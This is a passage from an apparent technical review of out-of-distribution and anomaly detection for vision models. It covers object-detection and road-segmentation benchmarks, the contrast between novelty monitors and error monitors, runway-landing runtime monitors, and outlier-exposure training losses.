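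The detector is trained to find the known classes and ignore everything else. A score computed from its output boxes may flag a camel that the detector has boxed and labeled as a horse, but it cannot flag a camel that the detector hasn't boxed at all.

The usual benchmark doesn't count this second kind of error. Du and colleagues introduced it in 2022 together with VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), a training method for detectors. The detector is trained on either Pascal VOC, which has 20 labelled classes, or BDD100k, a set of driving scenes. Researchers then run it on images from the COCO and OpenImages collections that are supposed to contain none of the known classes. Any box the detector predicts in those images must be wrong, so the benchmark treats it as OOD. It treats every box in the ID test images as correct. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates the two groups of boxes.

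Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, inspected the benchmark's images and found that many do contain known classes. People or parts of people appear in 106 of them and dining tables in 142. They also found that Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, often draws no box at all. When trained on Pascal VOC, it draws none in 27% of the OpenImages pictures and 36% of the COCO pictures, and when trained on BDD100k, none in 59% and 45%. Pictures without boxes have no effect on AUROC or FPR95, whatever they show.

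Even the boxes that do count may be unrelated to the unknown object. In one of their examples, the detector misses some camels and detects a car that isn't there. A score that flags the "car" gets full credit, even though the camels go undetected.

### Measuring what the detector missed

Montoya and colleagues removed the pictures that contained known classes, added new pictures and borrowed several measures from open-set object detection, a neighbouring field that aims to locate the unknown objects themselves. These measures compare the predicted boxes with the labelled positions of the unknown objects. A box matches an object if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is above one half.

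Suppose some pictures contain ten labelled unknown objects, and the detector draws boxes around four of them. The score flags three of the four as unknown and accepts the fourth as a dog. It also flags a box around an empty patch of wall.

- Unknown recall (R_U) is the share of unknown objects that the system finds and flags, here 3 of 10, or 30%.
- Normalised open-set error (nOSE) is the share that it finds but takes for a known class, here 1 of 10, or 10%.
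- Unknown precision (P_U) is the share of flagged boxes that match an unknown object, here 3 of 4, or 75%.

A fourth measure, AP_U, summarises precision over all levels of recall, like AUPR. The remaining 60% of the objects have no box. Changing the post-hoc score can move objects between the first two groups, but it can't reduce the share of objects without a box.

The new benchmark has 7,767 images in three groups. Two groups are for detectors trained on Pascal VOC. The "near" images show objects similar to a training class, such as foxes and bears (similar to dogs), zebras (horses) and laptops (televisions), and the "far" images show other objects. The near group also includes food and clothing, apparently because they tend to appear with two of the training classes, dining tables and people. The "farther" images are for detectors trained on BDD100k, whose driving scenes are less similar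 to COCO and OpenImages than VOC's images are, as measured by CLIP.

The table gives results on the COCO images for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a newer transformer-based detector. The last column is 100% minus the sum of R_U and nOSE, and varies slightly between the three scores.

| Detector and images | AUROC: MSP | GEN | Mahalanobis | R_U: MSP | GEN | Mahalanobis | Objects ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
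| Faster R-CNN, near | 73.8 | 87.4 | 59.8 | 10.2 | 26.1 | 0.2 | 55–60% |
| Faster R-CNN, far | 77.3 | 84.5 | 64.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 0.1 | 79–80% |
| Faster R-CNN, farther | 80.0 | 78.8 | 89.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 95% |
| RT-DETR, near | 94.2 | 74.9 | 96.6 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 76% |
| RT-DETR, far | 84.5 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 93% |
| RT-DETR, farther | 79.4 | 77.1 | 99.1 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 25.0 | 71–75% |

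The last row shows how misleading AUROC can be here. With the Mahalanobis distance, RT-DETR reaches an AUROC of 99.1% and an FPR95 of only 5.0%, yet it misses about three quarters of the unknown objects. The score identifies wrong boxes very well, but most of the unknown objects have no box to score.

The best score again depends on the network. GEN is the best of the three on Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC. On RT-DETR with the same training data, it flags practically nothing, because the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct boxes also accepts 97.7% of the wrong ones in the near images. The Mahalanobis distance shows the opposite pattern, with better results on RT-DETR than on Faster R-CNN. Activation shaping doesn't help either detector. ASH has a lower AUROC than plain energy in all 12 comparisons on the two detectors with ordinary training. On the farther COCO images with RT-DETR,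 its AUROC falls to 33.1%, well below chance. Training Faster R-CNN with VOS raises the AUROC of energy on the near COCO images from 86.5% to 90.0%, but R_U stays at about 25%.

Montoya and colleagues conclude that unknown objects are easier to find when they resemble known ones, but also easier to mistake for them. For classifiers, by contrast, near-OOD images are the hard ones. The comparison between near and far images supports this conclusion, since in each case the same detector ignores more of the far objects. This makes sense because a detector trained on dogs is more likely to draw a box around a fox than around a kite.

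The evidence for the farther images is weaker. On average the methods find fewer objects there, but RT-DETR with the Mahalanobis distance finds slightly more (25.0%, against 22.8% in the near images). The detectors for the near and farther images were also trained on different classes and pictures, so the effect of distance can't be separated from the effect of training.

However, the new measures need complete labels. On the farther COCO images, only 33% of the boxes that RT-DETR flags with the Mahalanobis distance match a labelled unknown object. Some of the others may contain unknown objects that nobody labelled, and P_U counts these as mistakes. AUROC and FPR95 don't have this problem, so Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

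All of these results also depend on the detector's confidence threshold. Lowering it would leave more boxes to score and might recover some of the ignored objects, but it would also let through more boxes that contain no object. The alternative is to train a separate monitor to look for missed objects.

### A score at every pixel

A segmentation network can't skip an object in this way because it computes logits for every pixel. Applying MSP or MaxLogit to those logits gives a map of how unfamiliar each part of the scene looks.

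Anomaly scores tend to be high along the outlines of ordinary objects. Suppose the logits for road and pavement are 10 and 2 in the middle of the road, so MSP is almost 1. At the kerb, where the prediction changes from one class to the other, both logits might be 8. MSP then drops to 0.5, which makes the kerb look anomalous, while the largest logit only falls from 10 to 8. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this kind of transition between classes may explain why MaxLogit raises fewer false alarms than MSP at boundaries, though it still raises many.

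They compared MSP and MaxLogit on their own benchmark, CAOS, which has a rendered part, StreetHazards, and a photographed part, BDD-Anomaly. Segmentation researchers usually report the reversed FPR95, the share of normal pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit lowered this rate from 33.7% to 26.5% on StreetHazards and from 24.5% to 14.0% on BDD-Anomaly. AUROC rose from 87.7% to 89.3% on StreetHazards and from 87.7% to 92.6% on BDD-Anomaly.

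Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using the probability of the network's "background" class, which covers everything outside the other classes, as an anomaly score. It did poorly, with an AUROC of 58.6% on StreetHazards and 69.7% on BDD-Anomaly. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, should reproduce unfamiliar objects badly, but it also did poorly as a detector (66.1% and 64.0%). Autoencoders work for finding faults in manufactured products, but street scenes are probably too varied for them.

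### MSP on RoadAnomaly21

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder test made from photographs. Its RoadAnomaly21 set has 100 pictures from the web, each of a different scene. Together they show 26 kinds of odd object, such as animals, jet skis, rickshaws and tents. The networks tested were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 classes. An object counts as an anomaly if it fits none of those classes, and it can appear anywhere in the picture.

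The table gives the results for MSP. Average precision is another name for AUPR, and anomalous pixels are the positive class here. Seven images that show both animals and vehicles are not in any of the three groups.

| Pictures | Number | Average precision | Reversed FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Animals only | 59 | 25.2% | 75.6% |
| Vehicles only | 23 | 30.2% | 71.9% |
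| Other objects only | 11 | 26.1% | 57.7% |

MSP has to flag 72% of the normal pixels to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, which makes it useless in practice. Anomalies make up about 14% of the evaluated pixels, so random guessing would give an average precision of about 14%, and MSP only doubles that. The results are poor for all three kinds of object. The lower figure for other objects comes from just 11 images, so it may be unreliable.

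MSP does even worse when objects are counted instead of pixels. Chan and colleagues divided the map into regions, using the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the test pixels. To count as a detection, a region had to overlap an anomaly by about half. MSP missed 233 of the 262 anomalies and produced 714 false regions. The segmentation network behind it scored 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation set, so a weak network doesn't explain these results.

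Other scores from image classification did no better. ODIN had a reversed FPR95 of 71.7%, and the Mahalanobis distance had 87.0%. In the same 2021 tests, a segmentation network trained with outliers did far better than any of them.

The Mahalanobis distance did much better on a set of photographs taken with the same set-up as Cityscapes, where its reversed FPR95 was 8.7%, against 40.5% for MSP. Pictures from the web differ from Cityscapes in camera, country and landscape, so even ordinary parts of the scene lie far from the training features. A car that drives only in streets and weather like those in its training data might therefore get much better results than RoadAnomaly21 suggests.

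Road surfaces cause similar trouble. The benchmark's second set, RoadObstacle21, shows objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on the road, and counts only pixels in the road area. MSP's average precision there was 69.3% on dark asphalt with leaves and 2.1% on a wet road that reflected the sun. Obstacle size also affects these figures, but a gap this wide suggests that the surface matters a good deal.

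### Pasted, rendered and photographed anomalies

Unusual objects are rare in traffic, so researchers have often made their own test images. The easiest way is to cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another, as the Fishyscapes benchmark does. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the editing is noticeable because the pasted objects are lit from the wrong side, stand at an odd angle and have edges that don't blend into the scene. Techniques for detecting doctored photographs can therefore find these objects without recognising that they are unusual.

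The objection is persuasive, but none of the results above measures how much these cues help. They probably help trained detectors most, since a network trained on pasted objects can learn to detect their edges. MSP was not trained to detect edges or lighting, so it may gain less.

StreetHazards avoids the problem by rendering the whole scene. Hendrycks and colleagues placed 250 3D models in CARLA, a driving simulator, which computed the light and shadows for the object and the street together. The objects include whales, pirate ships and grandfather clocks, and their size and position aren't always realistic. The lighting is correct, but a car is unlikely to encounter such objects, and the network also has to learn from simulated streets.

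BDD-Anomaly uses photographs and creates anomalies by leaving certain objects out of the training data. It removes every picture with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training set and tests the network on 810 of the removed pictures. The objects therefore appear in the scene as they would in life. However, they cover only three classes, and Chan and colleagues found labelling mistakes among them. The test also works only for networks trained without these classes, which excludes networks trained on Cityscapes because it includes all three.

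RoadAnomaly21 comes closest to natural anomalies because its pictures show odd objects that photographers came across in real scenes. However, the dataset is small and its scenes differ from the training data, so when a detector fails, it is hard to tell whether the odd object or the unfamiliar scene caused the failure. No existing dataset seems to combine real, varied anomalies with scenes that otherwise match the training data.

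### Known objects in the wrong arrangement

A scene can also be abnormal when every object in it belongs to a class the network was trained on. Teslas have mistaken traffic lights carried on a truck for working signals and braked for a stop sign printed on a billboard. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, cite both cases and recreate them in the CARLA simulator. They call these semantic anomalies, but "contextual anomaly" is a clearer name because no new class is involved.

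These scenes are not OOD by the usual definition, and a high MSP on the stop sign would be correct, because it is a picture of a stop sign. The mistake is treating the picture as an instruction to the driver, which a score for each object or pixel is unlikely to detect.

Ronecker and colleagues compared new scenes with a store of scenes that the car could handle safely. They used the DINOv2 backbone to turn each picture into 256 feature vectors, one for each small square patch. Their first method flags patches with no close match in the store. The second finds and outlines each object with two other networks, averages the feature vectors inside the outline and compares whole objects. Both methods then discard very small flagged areas. The table compares them with GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, which received the picture and a prompt with a few examples. For each method, the table gives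 the share of abnormal frames flagged, then the share of normal frames flagged.

| Scenes | GPT-4o | Patches | Whole objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a truck | 30% / 6% | 37% / 38% | 54% / 17% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 12% / 3% | 4% / 33% | 17% / 11% |
| Unknown objects, such as a robot | 62% / 8% | 57% / 33% | 37% / 18% |
| All | 33% / 3% | 36% / 36% | 44% / 17% |

Overall, the patch method does no better than chance, flagging abnormal and normal frames equally often. It does work to some extent on unknown objects, and Ronecker and colleagues conclude that it responds mainly to things that look new. In one truck scene, it flagged only the truck, a Cybertruck, because that model was missing from the store.

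Comparing whole objects works better on the two contextual anomalies. The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.51 over all scenes, against 0.47 for GPT-4o. The object method raises nearly six times as many false alarms as GPT-4o, though Ronecker and colleagues describe the two as comparable. If one frame in a hundred were abnormal, about 10% of GPT-4o's alarms would be correct, compared with under 3% of the object method's. Both methods do poorly on the stop sign, where the best result is 17%. Ronecker and colleagues suggest that looking at objects one at a time loses context, and that a detector may need to represent how objects in a scene relate to one another.

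### CAVE

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to everyday life with 361 real photographs and screenshots from four Reddit forums where people post things that are confusing, irritating or unsafe. Of these, 309 contain at least one anomaly and 52 are normal. The anomalies include missing or misplaced objects, strange colours or shapes, breaks in regular patterns, and signs that contradict themselves. Researchers did not arrange most of these anomalies, though some people may have staged the pictures they posted.

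The models get no list of known classes. They describe whatever is odd about the picture, and GPT-4o judges whether each description matches one written by people. Its judgements matched human ones on 90% of 50 checked pairs. The score is F1, so a model loses points for missing anomalies and for reporting ones that aren't there.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored highest at 51.2%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 46.0% and Claude at 43.3%. The best of five open models reached 36.7%. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in several steps raised its score to 56.6%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do.

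The test also resembles a puzzle more than a monitoring task. Six in seven pictures contain an anomaly, and each was posted because somebody found it striking. A model that always looks for something wrong will do well on this mix, but could still raise constant false alarms on pictures from an ordinary camera. Because GPT-4o is the judge, the scores may also favour descriptions that resemble its own.

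The models were much better at explaining an anomaly than at finding it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues told them what was odd and asked why, the judge accepted 85% of their explanations on average. The models therefore seem to have known how the world usually looks, and to have failed more often at seeing what was in the picture. They had particular trouble with spatial relations and broken patterns. In one picture, GPT-4o reported a missing chair although none of the places was empty.

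## Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

Most of the detectors described so far are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Failure detection instead targets wrong answers, which usually matter more to people who rely on a classifier. Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers often coincide, but not always. The table gives a made-up example of each combination.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
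|---|---|---|
| ID | A clear photograph of a goldfish, labelled "goldfish" | A clear photograph of a German shepherd, labelled as a similar breed |
| OOD | A zebra in thick fog, still labelled "zebra" | A Denison barb, labelled "goldfish" |

A novelty monitor should flag the bottom row, and an error monitor should flag the right-hand column. The two monitors should give the same result for each fish but different results for the dog and the zebra. The zebra counts as OOD only if the definition includes covariate shift. On benchmarks that reserve the term for new classes, the bottom-left cell is empty, because no known label can be right for a new class. Under either definition, only the error monitor should flag the dog.

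### The case for errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that errors are the real target and that novelty is only a stand-in for them. If f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) the correct answer, they define the model's scope as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

and call the task of flagging everything else out-of-model-scope detection. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining the network changes what its monitor should flag. Some researchers have moved this idea into the definition of OOD itself. Yang and colleagues cite several papers, including one by Averly and Chao, for a model-specific definition in which an image is ID if the model classifies it correctly and OOD otherwise. The foggy zebra could then be ID for one network and OOD for another.

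Errors are also easier to define than novelty. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps. At one step, a ResNet-34's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but it still labelled more than 80% of the pictures correctly. There is no clear step at which the pictures become OOD, but we can check whether the model labelled each one correctly. Errors also become hard to define when a picture is so corrupted that it no longer clearly shows a dog, for example.

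Guérin and colleagues then asked how safe a classifier would be with a perfect OOD detector, which they could simulate because they knew which test images were OOD. They used two small networks for each of three data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers) and paired each data set with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. In most tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed more under the other kinds of shift. All the missed errors were on ordinary test images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition.

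The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. If a fraction π of the images show new classes and the classifier has accuracy *a* on the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches this fraction of the errors:

π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

A perfect OOD detector catches every error on OOD images but none on the known classes. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images and a classifier that is 93% accurate on the known classes, it catches about 93% of all errors. But in a stream of 10,000 images of which 100 are OOD, a classifier with 76% accuracy, like the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, makes 2,376 errors on the known classes, so the detector catches only 100 of 2,476 errors, or 4%. Many of the errors it misses would be mix-ups between similar breeds, which may do less harm than mistaking an unknown disease for a known one.

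The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which accepts an image only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around those of the training images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not have the same lead at catching OOD images.

The choice between novelty and errors also affects how to build a monitor. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these had features far from the rest of their class, so the boxes had to be larger to include them. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified training images, the average share of errors caught by Outside-the-Box rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but consistent across the 54 tests. There is no reason to leave these images out when building a novelty monitor,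 because they are ID however the classifier labels them.

### Why MSP is hard to beat at catching errors

Yang and colleagues tested how well the same scores detect new classes and failures. In the failure test, a good score ranks correctly classified images above both misclassified ones and images of new classes. The table gives AUROC for this test, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. ImageNet-R contains restyled pictures of known classes.

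| Method | ImageNet with OpenImage-O | ImageNet with ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.0 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
| MaxLogit | 89.2 | 84.1 | 68.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 88.5 | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| Energy | 88.5 | 83.1 | 66.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 82.5 | 67.1 |
| ASH-B | 88.3 | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| ReAct | 80.4 | 65.7 | 47.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.5 | 65.9 | 58.4 |

MSP is best in every column and also came first in two further tests, with corrupted images and with sketches. ASH-B beat MSP at detecting the new classes in OpenImage-O, but it is 1.7 points behind MSP when misclassified images count as failures.

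To explain the reversal, Yang and colleagues compared how MSP and MaxLogit rank three groups of images. Images of new classes count as negatives in both tests, and the two scores ranked them almost identically. MSP ranked correctly classified images slightly higher. The main difference was that MaxLogit ranked *misclassified* ImageNet images higher, which helps in a test for new classes, where those images count as ID, and hurts in a test for failures.

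A made-up ranking of five images shows how one change can have both effects.

| Score | Ranking, highest first | AUROC, new classes | AUROC, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | right, right, right, new class, wrong | 75% | 100% |
| MaxLogit | right, right, wrong, right, new class | 100% | 83% |

MaxLogit's whole gain comes from the misclassified image, because both rankings already place the image of a new class below all three correctly classified images.

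This fits the reason for inventing MaxLogit, which was to keep the score from dropping when the classifier splits its probability between similar classes. That drop is useful for catching mistakes, because the classifier is most likely to be wrong in those cases. Yang and colleagues extend the explanation to newer detectors in general, though scores that use features could also gain in other ways.

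The usual threshold also favors detecting novelty over detecting errors. FPR95 is measured with the detector accepting 95% of ID images, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. If the classifier mislabels 24 of 100 ID images, the detector can reject only five of the 100, so it must accept at least 19 of the errors. A detector can therefore have a low FPR95 and still accept about four fifths of the classifier's mistakes on known classes.

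MSP's lead may not hold for every kind of network. On small networks, Guérin and colleagues found that adding ReAct to MSP or energy helped most clearly when they counted errors. On Yang and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, however, ReAct was among the worst methods at this task. Neither study covers large pretrained transformers.

### Is uncertainty the same as novelty?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that the usual scores are unsuited even to finding new classes. MSP and similar scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known label to give, while feature distances measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Neither is the same as measuring whether the image comes from a different distribution, and training a classifier only on known classes does not require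 it to learn the difference.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on only two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and trucks, and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled clear pictures of dogs as trucks. Its confidence in them was distributed almost exactly like its confidence in real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups.

Feature distance failed in a similar test. A ResNet-18 learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of dogs fell almost entirely among those of cats.

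Images of known classes can also cause uncertainty, for instance when they show several of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data, the output scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%. They also report that output scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but this example is less convincing because that class is contaminated with zebras.

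A classifier with three classes is an extreme case, and one trained on ImageNet has to learn much finer distinctions. To test how much these distinctions help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD images using features of both, although a real detector would not have the OOD images to train on. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

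A larger part of the error came from features that were irrelevant to distinguishing ID from OOD images. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most helpful feature directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But finding those directions required OOD images, and on one vision transformer the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Much of the necessary information is therefore in the features, but a detector fitted only on ID images has no way to select the useful part.

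Estimating how common each kind of input is doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, ID inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD inputs are drawn from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density from a model that fits the ID data perfectly has an AUROC of 86% when used as a score. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved far to the left, reaches 92%, because it gives smaller numbers higher density and the OOD inputs happen to be larger. The best score depends on where the OOD inputs lie, which can't be learned from ID data alone.

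Ensembles and other measures of uncertainty about a model's parameters have a related flaw. With enough ID data, this uncertainty nearly vanishes, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training data grew.

Li and colleagues concede that existing methods sometimes perform reasonably well on benchmarks, that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and that combining output scores with feature distances helps on some data. They also accept that a classifier with an extra "anything else" class can work if its training examples resemble the unknown inputs it will receive, but they consider this condition unrealistic for driving. They call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, but don't supply one.

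Their argument shows that these scores can't be reliable in general, but they can still be useful in particular cases, as the Mahalanobis distance was on the mouse livers. The argument also gives no reason to prefer error detection when the objects are new. A dog labelled as a truck is also an error, and the confidence score misses it whether the task is called novelty detection or error detection.

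### The case for novelty

Researchers can measure how well a monitor catches errors only on inputs whose correct answers they know. They have no such answers for conditions that nobody has recorded, so a low miss rate in testing does not guarantee a low miss rate in those conditions. A novelty monitor needs only familiar examples, and it can reject a strange input even if nobody knows how the network would handle it.

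A correct output on an unfamiliar input may also be luck. A network that can't recognize anything in dense fog but always answers "zebra" is right whenever the image shows a zebra. Under the out-of-model-scope definition, those images are within the network's scope and an ideal monitor accepts them, although they give no reason to trust the network's next answer. Luck and ability are easy to tell apart over many images, since a network that is right 95% of the time in fog is clearly not guessing. But measuring that accuracy requires labelled images of fog, and once those are available, fog is no longer an unseen condition.

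Some users want to find new objects for their own sake. Yang and colleagues mention two such uses, data collection and systems that keep learning new classes. A biologist looking for unrecorded species has little use for a monitor that mostly returns misclassified pictures of known species.

### Both kinds of monitor on a runway

An aircraft that lands by camera has to find the runway in each image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, for this task and combined three monitors:

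- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits for a normal approach, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees. It uses other sensors, not the image.
- The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The error monitor looks at the detector's logits and rejects outputs that fall outside boxes drawn around those of correct detections, much like Outside-the-Box.

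Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that don't use the network's own signals, because an unusual signal could come from an unfamiliar input or from a familiar one that the network gets wrong. Under their scheme, MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance are therefore error monitors, although researchers mostly test them on OOD images.

The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector hadn't seen in training. An output counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a false box, and a box must overlap the runway by at least 0.7 (intersection over union). Three measures, all shares of the whole test set, describe the result:

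- Safety gain is the share of images on which the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the detector is right and the monitor rejects the output anyway.

The first two always add up to the detector's error rate, which is 0.202 here. The table's last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate among the outputs that the monitors accept.

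| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Operating domain + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Operating domain + error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
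| OOD + error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

The operating-domain and OOD monitors lower the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, mostly because they reject so many images. Out of 1,000 images, they reject 349, of which 275 had correct outputs and 74 had errors. Rejecting 349 images at random would have caught about 70 errors, so an output that passes the monitors is hardly more trustworthy than one from the detector alone. Replacing the OOD monitor with the error monitor gives the same residual hazard and rejects 72 fewer correct outputs per 1,000 images.

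The OOD monitor does better when the images are corrupted. Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The next table shows four of the 15 results, with residual hazard followed by availability cost for each monitor.

| Corruption | Hazard with no monitor | OOD monitor | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, small | 0.246 | 0.173 / 0.267 | 0.192 / 0.082 |
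| Fog, medium | 0.261 | 0.062 / 0.587 | 0.204 / 0.086 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 0.816 | 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.769 / 0.085 |

Heavy noise makes the detector wrong on 82% of images, and the error monitor misses nearly all of these errors, perhaps because the noise distorts the signals it depends on. The OOD monitor removes the hazard completely, but only by rejecting every image. In medium fog, the detector is still right on 74% of images, and the OOD monitor rejects about four fifths of those correct outputs, which correspond to the foggy zebras in the first table. On medium frosted blur, the OOD monitor is no better than the error monitor, evidently because the blur changes the OOD monitor's four measurements too little.

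Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruptions are rare. Whether the OOD monitor is worth having depends on how rare they are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong output is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the error monitor alone is the best choice in the table for the ordinary test images. With the same weighting, adding the OOD monitor would be better if more than about 2% of images had heavy noise.

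In a real landing, a mistake would probably be far more than three times as harmful as a needless rejection. If it is more than about 4.7 times as harmful, however, rejecting every output and landing without the detector does the least harm on the ordinary images. Dario and colleagues likewise conclude that their monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

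## When does a trained monitor beat a simple score?

A simple score uses the network as it is. A trained monitor needs extra data, such as examples of unknown things or a record of the network's mistakes. Researchers use such data in three main ways:

- Outlier training changes the network itself. It adds images of unknown things to the training data, with a loss that makes the network respond to them differently.
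- An error predictor is a separate model. It learns from labelled images to tell those the network gets right from those it gets wrong.
- A comparison monitor also learns from errors, but it works by comparing the network's features with those of a foundation model, a large network trained on very varied images.

Trained monitors usually outperform simple scores in published comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. It is less certain how much of that margin carries over to new kinds of anomaly.

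### Two losses for outlier images

Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) over ID images + λ · average of L_OE(x′) over outliers

L_OE(x′) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, K is the number of classes and λ weights the second term. L_OE is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly across the classes. With five classes, the minimum is log 5, or about 1.61. If the network gives an outlier 96% for one class and 1% for each of the others, L_OE rises to 3.69. After training, the detector still uses the plain MSP score.

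Like cross-entropy, L_OE doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. The energy score depends on that level, so energy fine-tuning controls it directly. If s(x) is the log-sum-exp of the logits, the extra term is

L_energy = average of max(0, a − s(x))² over ID images + average of max(0, s(x′) − b)² over outliers

This loss pushes ID images to score at least a and outliers to score at most b. If a is 9 and b is 2, an ID image that scores 7 has a loss of 4, an outlier that scores 6 has a loss of 16, and an outlier that scores 1 has a loss of 0.

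A more obvious alternative is to add an "anything else" class, train it on the outliers, and use its probability as the OOD score.

### Apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared these methods on photographs of apple leaves, using a ResNet-18 that classifies each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, and the test outliers came from three other collections. The table gives AUROC instead of FPR95 because the paper doesn't state which class it treats as positive for FPR95.

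| Method | Training outliers | Balanced accuracy on leaves | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Energy | None | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | None | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| WOODS | Mixed with leaves, unlabelled | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | Labelled | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
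| Energy fine-tuning | Labelled | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra OOD class | Labelled | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The extra class is the best method on these results. Shah treats it as an upper bound because labelled outliers are rarely available from the start, and names energy fine-tuning as the strongest practical method. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images as the extra class, also labelled as outliers. The network with the extra class started from ImageNet weights instead of the finished leaf classifier, so it required more training but no more data.

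The near-perfect scores are probably due more to the easy task than to the method. Every ID image shows an apple leaf and no test outlier does, so the network only has to separate apple leaves from everything else. A new disease on an apple leaf would be much harder to catch. The original collection contains rarer classes and leaves with several diseases, but Shah removed these to simplify the problem and didn't use them as outliers.

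The simple scores in the table are also weak baselines. Comparing an image with its five nearest neighbours in the features of the classifier before fine-tuning gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers, so a post-hoc score closes most of the gap between MSP and energy fine-tuning. (Shah puts MSP at 58% in that comparison, which adds up to about 100% with the 41.5% in the table, so one of the two may have been computed with the score's sign reversed.) Replacing the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each class did nearly as well, also without using any outliers. Training still does better, since the same neighbour distance reached 98% after energy fine-tuning.

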